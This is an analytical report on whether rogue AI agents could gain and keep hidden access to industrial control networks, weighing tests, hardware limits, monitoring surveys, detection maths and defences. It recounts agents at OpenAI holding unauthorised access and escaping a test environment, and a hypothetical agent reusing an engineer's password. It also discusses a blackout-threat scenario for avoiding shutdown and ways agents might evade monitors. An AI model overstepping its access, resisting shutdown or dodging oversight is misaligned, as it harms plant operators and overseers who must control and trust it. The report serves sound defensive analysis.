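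The agencies think the hackers are probably doing "persistent reconnaissance", which means returning to the same kinds of sites to learn about them, refine their tools and prepare for later disruption. This is the closest any published account comes to linking AI with a long-term presence around industrial controllers, but the hackers are the ones persisting, and they use AI to write their scripts. The agencies do not say how long the hackers kept access to any one controller.

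Reporters connected the warning to the attacks on American water systems that had begun in July. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, notes that the scripts target a type of device that played a key role in those attacks. This does not show that AI-written scripts disrupted any town's water. The attacks had limited physical effects, although officials in some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

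Much less is public about the British case. On 22 August, The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a UK power plant at around the time the American attacks began. It said the plant shut down for four days but the wider electricity supply was unaffected. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios he had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. He said important details were still unknown, including the type of plant and which devices the hackers had reached.

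Neither case is good evidence about AI agents, because human hackers could have carried out both with little or no help from AI. The experts who spoke to Axios mostly described AI as reducing the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. For example, Mueller said hackers once had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it, but now they can use a model to learn how it works.

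### Minutes and hours, not months

The tests all measure whether an AI can reach, understand or disturb industrial equipment, and they stop soon after it does.

| Test | Equipment | What the AI started with | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | Physical equipment in an isolated laboratory | A compromise at the network's edge | Just over 16 minutes to the control network |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real controllers, simulated processes | A connection to the controller and a description of the process | Up to 1 hour per run |
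| AISI | Simulated | Access to the network | Not published |
| Forescout | One real controller | An existing attack and a researcher's help | About 8.5 hours for the final stage |
| Frenos | None | Information about the target | Not published |
| Anthropic | Simulated water plant | Tools that researchers had built | 3 hours |

Of the five conditions for persistence, these tests mostly cover gaining access, and the testers usually did the first part of that themselves. They also supplied the computers and the connection to the model. Nobody replaced a server or changed a password during a test. The unplanned incidents at OpenAI, where agents kept unauthorised access for nine and then twelve days, lasted far longer than any of these tests.

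Booz Allen's index comes a little closer, because one of the stages it scores is a "foothold", which it defines as a stable presence in the network. But the foothold is only a step towards taking control, and the model doesn't have to maintain it for any minimum time. Booz Allen also collects security logs and data from intrusion-detection sensors during its tests to check that the models did what they claimed. The same records might show when a defender could first have noticed the model, but the index does not score this.

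A test of persistence would have to run for months, since human hackers stayed inside for about nine months in the best-documented cases. Testers would need to record when the agent first gained access, when it finally lost it, and which restarts, password changes and repairs happened in between. They would also need to record separately how long the model itself was running, since an agent needs both access and a running model to persist.

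A test also needs to record more than one date for detection. The logs may contain a trace of the agent on the first day, an alert may follow a week later, and staff may take another month to realise what the alert means. At OpenAI and at the smaller Polish heat plant, the warning signs were on record for days before anyone understood them. A test that reported only whether the system detected the agent would count cases like these as successes for the defender.

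The staff in such a test would need to do their normal work, including dealing with faults and contractors, without knowing whether an agent was present. Otherwise they would investigate every oddity, and detection would look easier than it is. Testers should therefore record how many innocent events the staff investigated and how many runs without an agent ended in a false alarm.

Such a test would be expensive, because it would need a realistic plant, its staff and a model running for months. It would also avoid the gaps in the record of human intrusions, because testers would know about every run, including the agents that staff caught on the first morning and any that nobody had found by the end. AISI says it is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which should produce some of the missing figures on detection, but figures on duration will require much longer runs.

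## Where would the agent run, and what would it need to stay there?

A capable language model needs thousands of times more memory than a typical controller has. An agent in an industrial network would therefore have to run in a data centre outside the plant, on an ordinary computer inside it, or on a system the plant's owner had set up for its own AI.

### Why a language model does not fit in a controller

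A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets during training. To run at a useful speed, the model needs all of them in the computer's memory. The space they take up is roughly:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Storing a model takes as many bytes as its number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but people who run models on small computers commonly round them to 4 bits, which makes the model slightly worse. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, needs about 4 gigabytes (GB), and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB. Both need more memory for the text they are processing, and agents use a lot of it because they keep rereading their instructions, notes and earlier results.

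Controllers have far less memory. A Siemens data sheet (2024) for a mid-range PLC lists 300 kilobytes for the control program and 1.5 megabytes (MB) for data. The 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2,200 times as much as the two combined, and the trillion-parameter model about 280,000 times as much. The 1.5 MB could hold about 3 million parameters at 4 bits each. That is too few for a language model that can plan, but enough for the small predictive models that, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern controllers already run to spot anomalies or balance loads.

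The same PLC takes a memory card of up to 32 GB, which is enough to store the smaller language model but not to run it. Siemens compares the card to a PC's hard drive and the controller's work memory to a PC's RAM, and the owner cannot expand this controller's work memory. The controller would have to read the whole model from the card, piece by piece, for each word or part of a word, because a typical small model uses all its parameters every time. If the card delivered 20 MB a second, each pass would take more than three minutes. Splitting the model among controllers would require more than 2,000 of them, each with a modified program, and would flood the control network with traffic.

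Bigger controllers narrow the gap only a little. *Advanced Controllers SIMATIC S7-1500 with ET 200MP*, a 2017 Siemens brochure, lists 6 MB for programs and 20 MB for data in the largest standard models of that series. Siemens also sells software controllers, which do a PLC's job on an industrial PC, and lists up to 10 MB for programs and 100 MB for data in them. But the PC itself may have several gigabytes to spare, so a small language model might fit beside the control program. As a host for an agent, such a machine is better treated as an ordinary computer than as a PLC.

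### Three arrangements

| Condition | Model outside the plant | Small model on a plant computer | Agent the operator installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | Needs a way through the boundary | Needs a way in for itself and a file of several gigabytes | The operator lets it in |
| Have somewhere to run | Needs computers elsewhere | **Hardest:** few plant computers can run a capable model | The operator supplies it |
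| Reach the model | **Hardest:** depends on a connection across the boundary | No outside contact needed | The operator allows the connection |
| Survive restarts and repairs | A rebuild can remove the foothold but not the model | A rebuild removes both | The operator restarts it |
| Go unnoticed | Leaves traffic at the boundary | Puts an unusual load on the computer | **Hardest:** the operator knows it is there and may check its work |

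An agent whose model runs outside the plant would operate much as human hackers already do, with only a stolen account or a small program inside and the decisions made elsewhere. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked this way, running on OpenAI's own computers throughout. Such an agent can use the strongest model available to it, so it loses little ability while the connection holds. If the connection drops, a program left behind could still carry out fixed instructions, as the Industroyer malware did in Kyiv, but it could not adapt to a change such as an engineer replacing a relay that morning.

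A defender could expect to see traffic between the plant and an unfamiliar address, or a remote login that matches no scheduled work. Each step the agent takes requires a message to the model and a reply, so traffic grows as the agent does more work. The company hosting the model would also have records.

A small model on an engineering workstation or SCADA server needs no outside connection, but it is limited by that computer's hardware. A workstation with 16 GB of memory could hold the 8-billion-parameter model. Without specialised AI chips, the model's speed would depend mainly on how fast the workstation could read its memory. At 40 GB a second, the model could produce about ten words or word fragments a second if the plant's software left the machine free, which is slow for an agent but not prohibitively so.

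The greater loss is in ability. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on real controllers, Kimi K2.7 succeeded far less often than GPT 5.5. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot, built the original K2 with about a trillion parameters, so even a model far too large for a plant workstation may do poorly at this work. A model with less than a hundredth as many parameters would probably do worse, although the researchers did not test one. It would also have no access to online manuals or to a stronger model that might help it. This part of the comparison is the most likely to go out of date, because small models keep improving and some factories already own AI chips, for example to inspect products by camera.

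A model running inside the plant would leave its traces on the computer itself. It would take up several gigabytes in a file that nobody had installed, and it would keep the processor busy whenever it was working. An operator might notice only that the screen had become slow.

### An agent that the operator installed

An agent installed by the plant's owner already has most of what an intruder would have to obtain. The owner gives it an account, a computer to run on and a connection to its model, and restarts it after a power cut. Staff expect it to be on the network, so it has to hide only its actions there.

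An agent counts as rogue only when it keeps working against its owner's and developer's wishes with nobody directing it. This excludes an agent that hackers have hijacked, and one that makes an ordinary mistake of the kind a hurried technician could make. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* gives a hypothetical example of such a mistake. An engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster, and it deletes some old files that turn out to be production records the plant needs for compliance reviews, stored on a shared drive.

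Suppose a utility assigns an agent to keep a maintenance schedule up to date. The agent needs readings from a server it isn't allowed to use, so it finds an engineer's saved password and logs in with it. It then records the password in its notes so that the next run can use it too. The agent now has lasting access that the utility never approved and nobody knows about. The agents at OpenAI kept access in much the same way.

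That access is useful only while the utility keeps running agents that can read the notes. Replacing the model could end or start the behaviour, since a new model may treat the same instructions differently.

The operator's permissions are the main limit on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read a copy of the plant's data can give bad advice, but it cannot open a breaker unless it gains more access. An agent that runs in an engineer's session can do whatever the engineer can. Manufacturing Business Technology calls this "shadow AI access" and says it can arise even in plants that have never formally approved an AI agent, because an employee may install one or an approved office program may include one.

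The traces would be in the agent's activity records, which someone could compare with what the operator had asked for. This is hard if the agent uses an engineer's account, because the records do not show which of the two acted. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Wilden reports that this is one reason utilities have not deployed AI more widely.

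### What utilities have installed so far

Utilities mostly use AI for analysis and office work. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the common uses. According to a commentary in POWER Magazine, utilities are slowly adopting lower-risk tools that do not endanger operations, such as billing automation and demand forecasts.

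Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to look for equipment problems and improve its inspections and maps. It also reports that the New York Power Authority uses AI on drone data to decide where vegetation needs managing. In each case, the AI provides information, and employees can decide what to do with it.

Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water utility in South Carolina, announced in September 2026 that it would use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", but declined to say which processes. The announcement was mainly about financial planning and forecasting electricity demand, and the utility's finance chief said that people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management. The utility is also giving several hundred Google Gemini licences to staff across the organisation.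 These plans bring AI tools into the offices of a company that runs a control network, without putting an agent in that network.

Emerald AI, a company whose software coordinates power use between utilities and data centres, works closer to grid operations. A utility that is short of power uses the software to ask a data centre to draw less from the grid, and the software turns the request into targets for the data centre's computing, cooling, batteries and backup generators. The utility and the data centre agree in advance how large, long and frequent these reductions can be. Emerald AI told Utility Dive that its software does not directly control either side's operations and that utilities "retain full dispatch authority". Software that misbehaved within those limits could still change how much power a large customer used.

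AI may move closer to the control room. In *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Larson (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect manufacturers to sell more devices with AI to do engineering work and change how equipment is controlled.

Nobody has a full count of the AI systems already in use. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to file a complete inventory of their AI systems and their rules for using them, because the extent of that use "remains unclear". The order covers only one state, and an inventory compiled by management might miss agents that employees installed themselves.

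### The allied principles of December 2025

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Its four principles are that owners should understand AI's particular risks, check that they have a good reason to use it in OT, set up rules and testing for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance creates no legal duties.

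The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can invent plausible but false information. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warn that a problem with an AI in direct control can escalate before operators know about it.

The guidance favors a design that sends data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. One hypothetical system in the guidance would predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If an owner built that system to the favored design, the plant would send out sensor readings and maintenance records, the AI would look for signs of trouble in this copy, and engineers would review its recommendations through their usual process for approving changes. An agent running in this system would have no connection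 to the generator. It could still persuade engineers to replace a healthy part, and it would hold detailed information about the plant, but it could not persist in the control network because it would never have had access to it.

Other parts of the guidance would make it easier to detect an agent that departs from its instructions. The agencies want owners to list every AI component, record each one's inputs and outputs, and log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. The separate identity would solve the problem of the shared engineer's account. The agencies also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, because owners will hesitate to switch off an agent if the plant cannot run without it.

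The agencies suggest asking manufacturers whether their AI can run on the owner's premises without a constant internet connection. Running it there helps segmentation by removing an outside link, but it may also bring into the plant the powerful computers that a small unauthorized model would otherwise lack. The guidance does not discuss this trade-off. The recommendation still seems right, because a permanent outside connection is useful to ordinary hackers today, while a hidden local model remains hypothetical. However, owners who buy such computers should monitor them as closely as any other part of the control system.

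### Could a rogue agent get computing power of its own?

An agent that nobody installed needs computers that somebody pays for, at least if its model runs outside the plant. METR's 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* describes agents that earn money, for instance through online scams, and spend it on AI chips to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening at scale, and thought the authorities would struggle to shut down agents spread over many hidden sites.

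METR asked what sufficiently capable agents could do, and did not show that any existing agent could do it. In early 2026, it still judged that agents could not make a rogue deployment very robust.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, describes AI that might be able to persist in these networks. Such an agent could run a whole hacking campaign for weeks or months without human supervision, at the level of a good criminal group. At a minimum, it could carry out an operation that would occupy ten experienced hackers for several months, with a budget of up to $1 million. It would also have to maintain its own computers and avoid being shut down.

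Ee and colleagues' forecast extends two trends. In METR's software tests, GPT-5.2 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about six and a half hours, and that task length had been doubling roughly every seven months. Reaching a month of human work would take about five more doublings, which puts the date in late 2028. In AISI's hacking tests, the starting length is shorter, at 1 hour and 20 minutes, and the doubling time is eight months, which puts the date in the second quarter of 2030. They call this a rough sketch and warn that the trends may not continue.

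The dates could be too late, because the starting points are from 2025 and developers have since released much stronger models. They could also be too early for an agent that has to stay hidden, because succeeding half the time isn't good enough. When METR required success in 80 percent of attempts, GPT-5.2's task length fell from six and a half hours to 55 minutes. An agent in a plant would need to be even more reliable. If it had a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed each day, independent of the other days, it would have about a 7 percent chance of lasting nine months. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a daily chance of about 99.7 percent.

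A typical server for running large models has eight AI chips with 80 GB of memory each, for a total of 640 GB. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on one such server, but a model ten times larger would need about eight. Companies that rent out these servers want payment and can ask customers to identify themselves. However, many companies rent out AI chips, and a check that works at the largest ones may not work at all of them. An agent that uses stolen computing power could be discovered if the owner looks into the electricity bill or the missing capacity.

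The agent would also need a model to run. Developers guard the parameters of their strongest models, so copying one out of the company may be harder than finding a computer for it. An agent could avoid stealing a model by taking only its instructions and notes to a different one, either one anyone can download or one a company sells as a service. Whether it would still be the same agent is debatable, but that makes little difference to the network's owner. At OpenAI, access had already passed from agents on one model to agents on another.

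Even a well-equipped rogue agent would lack the government protection that the best-known hackers in utility networks have. Volt Typhoon and Sandworm work from countries that don't extradite them, so they can lose all access to a utility and try again the next year. A rogue agent depends on physical computers in particular places, and no government would have an obvious reason to protect those computers.

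It seems possible but unproven that an agent could support itself with its own computing power. Most of these objections do not apply to an agent that a company already runs and pays for, so that route looks more likely in the next few years.

### Why would an agent choose an industrial network?

An agent would have little reason to run its model on an industrial network. The controllers there have a few megabytes of memory and the workstations may be ten years old, whereas ordinary data centres have far more computing power and more varied traffic. Plant equipment stays in place for a long time with few restarts and little monitoring, but this mainly helps an agent that keeps only a foothold there and runs its model elsewhere.

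Industrial networks control physical equipment. In the most extreme scenario, an agent hides in a power grid and threatens a blackout if anyone tries to shut it down. To do this, it would have to value its own survival, plan months ahead and expect people to give in. The threat would also reveal its presence, and a blackout could cut power to the data centre running its model. No public case comes close to this, and the agents at OpenAI showed little interest in their own survival.

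An agent could also end up in a control network without choosing to. For instance, a plant's computer could have installed the malicious software package that a Claude model published during Anthropic's tests. Such an agent would have no particular reason to stay, but access it had forgotten about could remain until somebody removed it.

An agent's most plausible motive for staying in a control network is an assigned task. 80,000 Hours argues that developers train models to be very aggressive about solving the problems they are given, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them. Most tasks give an agent no reason to access industrial equipment, but an agent asked to cut a factory's energy costs or predict which transformer will fail next might do better with live readings from the control network, and it would have a reason to keep that access until the job ended.

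## Would operators notice?

An operator with good monitoring gets many chances to notice an intruder, whether a person or an AI agent. Most operators lack such monitoring, and even those that have it must recognise when an alert indicates an intrusion.

### How monitoring works

Monitoring usually starts with a copy of the network's traffic. Engineers can set the switches that carry messages between devices to send a duplicate of each message to a sensor. The sensor only receives copies, so it cannot delay or block a command that the plant needs. But it receives no traffic from switches that aren't connected to it, from most serial cables, or from inside a single computer.

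Monitoring software uses these copies to build an inventory, a list of every device that has sent a message. Staff compare the list with their network drawings. A contractor's forgotten modem appears on it only after it sends a message. The inventory is also little help against an intruder using the plant's own computers, because those computers belong on the list.

Next, the software builds a baseline, a record of which devices normally communicate with each other. After a few weeks, it might have recorded that the SCADA server polls the same forty devices every few seconds, and that the engineering workstation connects to a controller about twice a month. If the workstation then contacts twelve controllers on a Sunday night, the software raises an alert.

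A baseline includes whatever was happening when the software recorded it. At Littleton, the hackers had been in the network for about six months when Dragos began installing sensors. Traffic to China stood out because a small Massachusetts utility had no reason to send any, but less conspicuous traffic could have become part of the baseline. Baselines also cause false alarms when engineers replace equipment or a contractor visits. If the software checks 10,000 connections a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have ten false alarms a day to investigate.

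Some sensors can also interpret industrial commands. The protocols that controllers use have different messages for reading a value, changing a value and loading a new program, so these sensors can raise an alert when a computer that has only ever read values starts changing them. This works less well when a normal command comes from the usual computer, as in Ukraine in 2015, when hackers used the operators' own screens.

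Network sensors cannot monitor what happens inside a computer. Operators can do this by installing endpoint detection software on their Windows machines, as the large Polish heat and power plant had done. The software records which programs start, who logs in and which files change. Most controllers cannot run it, and it may have trouble distinguishing an administrator from an intruder who is using the administrator's account and tools.

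Controllers need a different check, in which an engineer or scheduled software reads out the controller's program and compares it with the plant's approved copy. This can reveal an altered program even if nobody was monitoring the network when the change happened. But it shows only what was in the controller at the time of the check, and it may not cover the firmware. The computer used to read the program must also be free of malware, as the Stuxnet case showed.

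Finally, operators can compare their screens with the physical process. If the screen shows a half-full tank and a separate gauge on the tank shows it nearly full, either something has failed or someone has interfered. Stuxnet fed operators at Natanz normal readings, which an independent instrument might have contradicted. But a gauge can't reveal an agent that keeps its access without altering the process.

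### How much monitoring exists

In the SANS Institute's survey of 330 professionals, 49 percent of industrial organisations had detection tools designed for control systems (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). Of those, only 26 percent called the tools highly effective. According to Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security*, 10 percent of respondents had full visibility at Level 2, where SCADA servers and operator screens sit.

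Muncaster reports that in the 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners, 13 percent claimed to see every stage of an attack across IT and OT, the same share as the year before, and 43 percent named budget as a barrier to better detection. The share of organisations that had an incident rose from 22 to 34 percent. Some of that rise may come from a different mix of respondents, because the share reporting stolen intellectual property also jumped from 6 to 31 percent, a large change for one year.

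Operators may also think they are better prepared than they are. Honeywell, which makes control systems, surveyed more than 600 industrial security leaders and found that 88 percent called their OT security programmes mature, but only 21 percent had a complete inventory of their OT devices (described in gHale, 2026, *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk*). Without a complete inventory, staff can't easily tell an intruder's device from one that somebody forgot to list.

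Dragos's figures come from its own work for clients, so they depend less on how companies rate themselves. In its 2026 review, 46 percent of assessments found adequate monitoring of the OT network, and built-in tools set off no alert in 56 percent of penetration tests. Dragos sells monitoring, and it is hard to know which way its mix of clients biases the results. Companies that hire Dragos may care more about security than most, or they may hire it because they have had trouble.

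Dragos (2026) also announced that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, against an industry-wide average of 42. Robert Lee, its chief executive, said this proves that better detection leads to a better response. The comparison doesn't prove this, because organisations that can afford full monitoring probably also have more security staff and better backups. The two averages may also measure different periods, since Dragos' press release elsewhere describes the 42 days as dwell time, which would exclude containment. Ransomware attackers also reveal themselves by demanding money, so an agent that demanded nothing could stay much longer than either average.

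### How quickly operators find intruders

Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that operators in the 2026 SANS survey detected 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025. The fall is probably less serious than it sounds. Christopher's figures for 2025 add up to only 49 percent, and only about 73 of his respondents had an incident, so the eight-point difference could easily be chance. Detection has improved since 2019, when most organisations that had an incident took two to seven days to detect it, according to SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024).

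The slow cases matter more for persistence. In Christopher's survey, 17 percent of incidents took more than a month to discover and 6 percent took at least seven months. For another 13 percent, respondents did not know how long discovery took. The survey also leaves out intrusions that nobody had found.

Dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38 percent of the incidents in 2026, more than any other method. This is fairly good evidence that monitoring works where operators have it, although both surveys were sponsored by companies that sell it, Dragos in 2025 and Claroty in 2026 (according to Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*). But 72 percent of the incidents in 2026 also caused downtime, and staff would have noticed many of those without any special software. An agent that avoided causing downtime would not alert staff in this way.

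Staff also need to understand what they have noticed. Dragos found that 30 percent of its incident response cases began as operational problems that the owner could not explain, and that 82 percent of organisations had no clear criteria for when to open a security investigation into such a problem. Staff at the smaller Polish plant and at OpenAI misread the warning signs. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes a related problem, in which a security team detects an intruder but knows too little about the industrial process to see why the intrusion matters.

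This failure is probably cheaper to fix than a lack of sensors. A plant could decide in advance, for example, to check the traffic logs and the controller's program whenever a controller stops without explanation. Such a rule would have been useful at Petro Rabigh after the first shutdown.

### The American rule for grid networks

American regulators have decided that part of the electricity industry must monitor traffic inside its control networks. Earlier rules concentrated on the boundary, so operators didn't have to watch for an intruder who crossed it with a contractor's valid login and then moved between machines. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the federal energy regulator, FERC, approved the first version of a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard meant to close this gap.

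The standard requires a company to monitor its internal traffic for unusual activity and evaluate what it finds, keep the data about that activity, and protect the data from tampering. The tampering requirement addresses what happened at the Polish wind and solar farms, where the hackers wiped the firewall logs. The retention requirement is weak against long intrusions because it covers only activity that the company has judged to be anomalous. Traffic that nobody thought suspicious in March may be gone when investigators want it in December.

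NERC sorts grid computer systems into high, medium and low impact by how much they could harm the grid. Its CIP-015 standard covers all high-impact systems, but covers medium-impact systems only if someone outside the protected network can reach them through an ordinary two-way network connection. On 10 August 2026, FERC approved a second version, which adds supporting systems such as firewalls, login servers and the computers that control door locks. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) sets out the deadlines.

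| From 1 October | Sites | What they must monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Control centres | Traffic inside the protected network |
| 2029 | Control centres | Login, firewall and door-access systems as well |
| 2030 | Other covered sites, such as substations and power stations | Traffic inside the protected network |
| 2031 | Other covered sites | Login, firewall and door-access systems as well |

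Industry associations opposed the extension, telling FERC that companies lacked the money, equipment and staff, and that using several monitoring tools would produce more false alarms and tire out the people handling them. The concern about false alarms is reasonable, but FERC was right to go ahead, since hackers came in through firewalls at Littleton and in Poland. The companies themselves mostly accepted the result, and *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, records 87 percent approval in the industry ballot.

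The standard has large exclusions: every low-impact system, and medium-impact systems with no outside connection. NERC studied these systems separately in its *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* (2024). The second exclusion depends on owners knowing about all their connections. In Poland, the grid operator's rule did not account for the cable that the hackers used.

NERC (2026) has since found that most of the OT that keeps the grid running is now outside the high- and medium-impact categories, partly because so much of it belongs to smaller wind, solar and battery sites. Federal law also excludes local distribution from the grid that these standards protect. Littleton, a local distributor, would therefore probably not have to monitor anything under this rule, and neither would a water works or a factory.

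Some evidence suggests that regulation helps. Christopher found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half as many financial losses and safety effects. But regulated companies tend to be larger, so they might have done better anyway.

### The chance of staying hidden for 43 weeks

Even a small chance of discovery adds up if an intruder stays long enough. Let *h* be the chance that an operator discovers the intruder in any one week. The chance of remaining hidden for *t* weeks is then:

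(1 − h)^t

Forty-three weeks is about 300 days, the length of stay that Dragos reported at Littleton.

| Chance of discovery each week | Still hidden after 13 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 43 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 59% | 42% |
| 5% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 10% | 25% | 6% | 1% |

An operator who raises the weekly chance of detection from 2 to 10 percent therefore cuts the intruder's chance of lasting 43 weeks from about two in five to one in a hundred. Nobody has measured *h* directly, but a rough estimate from Christopher's figures is about 5 percent a week, because about a third of the intrusions still undiscovered after one month remained so after six. This estimate rests on only about a dozen incidents, and it is probably too high because respondents could report only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

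Suppose an agent has access to ten sites, and its discovery at any one of them exposes the other nine. To remain hidden for 43 weeks, it has to avoid discovery for 430 site-weeks. If the chance of discovery at each site is 2 percent a week, its chance of remaining hidden is about 0.02 percent, or one in 6,000. If these assumptions were realistic, an agent could spread widely or stay for a long time, but it could rarely do both.

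The calculation makes three assumptions that are not quite true: the chance of discovery is the same every week, one week's result does not affect the next, and every site is equally likely to find the intruder.

The weekly chance of detection changes over time. Operators in Christopher's survey found about half of their intruders on the first day. If they had kept finding half of the remainder every day, almost no intruder would have lasted a month, but 17 percent did. An intruder is probably easiest to notice while it is getting in and exploring. The chance can also rise later, for instance when a utility installs sensors or a contractor replaces a server.

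Differences between sites matter even more. Suppose half of all plants have no monitoring and never find an intruder, while the other half have a 4 percent chance of finding one each week. The average is still 2 percent. After 43 weeks, 59 percent of intruders are still hidden, compared with 42 percent if every plant had a 2 percent chance. After two years the figures are 51 and 12 percent, and by then almost all the remaining intruders are in the unmonitored plants. An average detection rate can therefore look adequate while a large group of small utilities has almost no chance of noticing anything.

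The ten-site result is the most sensitive to these assumptions. If the ten sites are drawn at random from the same mixture of plants, the agent's chance of keeping all of them secret rises from 0.02 percent to about 0.5 percent. If all ten are unmonitored, it is 100 percent. Discovery at one site exposes the others only if investigators learn enough to recognise the agent elsewhere and the victim tells someone. CERT Polska needed more than three months to explain the break-in at the smaller plant. If the sites share no information, an agent that faces a 2 percent weekly chance of discovery at each would still have access to about four of the ten after 43 weeks.

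*Discovery* in this calculation also means that somebody understands what has happened. If the chance of an alert is 10 percent each week but staff dismiss four alerts out of five, the weekly chance of discovery is only 2 percent.

### Are agents easier to notice than people?

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expect agents to be harder to detect than human hackers (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon et al., 2026). The researchers are mainly concerned with agents that attackers deploy, but much of their reasoning would apply to a rogue agent.

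The researchers' main argument is that agents may be hard to recognise because they can adapt. Defenders often identify hackers by their habits, such as reusing code or following the same sequence of steps. An agent can write new code for each task and vary its methods, so a description of one attack may not match the next. The researchers point to malware that Google documented in 2025, which prompted a language model to rewrite its code every hour. They also expect agents to keep their activity below the level that triggers an alert and to resemble the legitimate AI agents that companies are installing.

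The argument that an agent could avoid detection by varying its code is stronger for an office network than for a control network. Varying the code helps against antivirus software, but monitoring that compares traffic with a baseline flags any departure from normal. Because control traffic is so regular, an agent that kept changing its behaviour might be easier to notice.

Patience is a more serious concern. An employer has to pay a person a salary to watch a dull network for nine months, while software can wait at almost no cost. But the best human hackers, such as Volt Typhoon, are already patient, and OpenAI's agents, which were trying to finish tasks on limited budgets, did not come close to matching their restraint. Cheap, patient agents would mainly let more intruders afford to behave like Volt Typhoon.

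Agents also tend to take many actions, which gives defenders more to find. Suppose each action has a one in a thousand chance of leading to discovery. A person who takes 50 actions a week has about a 5 percent chance of discovery that week, while an agent that takes 500 has about a 39 percent chance. The real difference would be smaller, because the actions are not independent. If monitoring software misses a certain kind of login once, it will probably miss it the next hundred times.

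Mittelsteadt and colleagues recognise this advantage for defenders. Barriers inside a network may not stop an agent that learns from failure, but they force it to try repeatedly, and each attempt is another opportunity to catch it. The researchers cite modelling in which even a modest improvement in detection sharply reduces an attacker's chance of success. The table above shows the same pattern, because the weekly chance of detection has a large effect when it applies over many weeks.

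The record so far suggests that agents make conspicuous mistakes, such as crashing the server at OpenAI and disabling the controller in Forescout's test. Such mistakes help with detection only if somebody is monitoring the system. OpenAI's agents also left evidence of their coordination on a message board that investigators could read. However, most of those agents were not trying to hide from people, so their carelessness is weak evidence of how a more cautious agent would behave.

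An agent also needs a model, which gives the model's provider a chance to notice it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack around 30 organisations. AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic could see the whole campaign because the hackers ran all of it through Claude. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers are already dividing their work among several models, so each provider sees only fragments. They also warn that no provider can monitor a model that attackers run on their own computers.

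Today's agents are probably easier to notice than Volt Typhoon in a plant with good monitoring, and about as hard to notice as any other intruder in a plant with none. They may not stay easier to notice, because developers have already replaced the models behind most of this evidence. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet et al.), a summary of the same research, predicts that agent attacks will become "far more challenging for defenders to detect".

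One proposal is to give AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure a digital identity that operators can verify and log. A rogue agent from outside would probably not carry one, so if every authorised agent did, unidentified automated activity would be suspicious. Other proposals are decoy systems that attract agents, which would give defenders their first systematic record of how agents behave inside a network, and AI tools that sort through alerts. Such tools are already spreading. Muncaster reports that a third of organisations in the SANS survey are using AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies in real time.

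Identity checks would be less useful against an agent the operator had installed, because the agent would have valid credentials and its connections would already be in the baseline of normal traffic.

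## Which defences would constrain an agent most?

Cutting two-way contact between a control network and the outside world would constrain an AI agent more than any other defence, because an agent whose model runs elsewhere needs a reply from that model before every step. Most utilities should take several cheaper measures first, though, including taking controllers off the open internet. The hackers who reached controllers in 2026 mostly found them there, and an agent could too.

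Antivirus software and traffic alerts have to recognise an intruder, so a more capable one may get past them. Disconnecting a controller from outside networks works without recognising the intruder, so it is as effective against a skilled group like Volt Typhoon as against a beginner. Firewalls, login checks and lists of approved programs fall in between, because they apply the same rule to everyone but are software, and AI models have become good at finding flaws in software. The agents at OpenAI got out of their test environment through previously unknown flaws.

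### Closing the ways in

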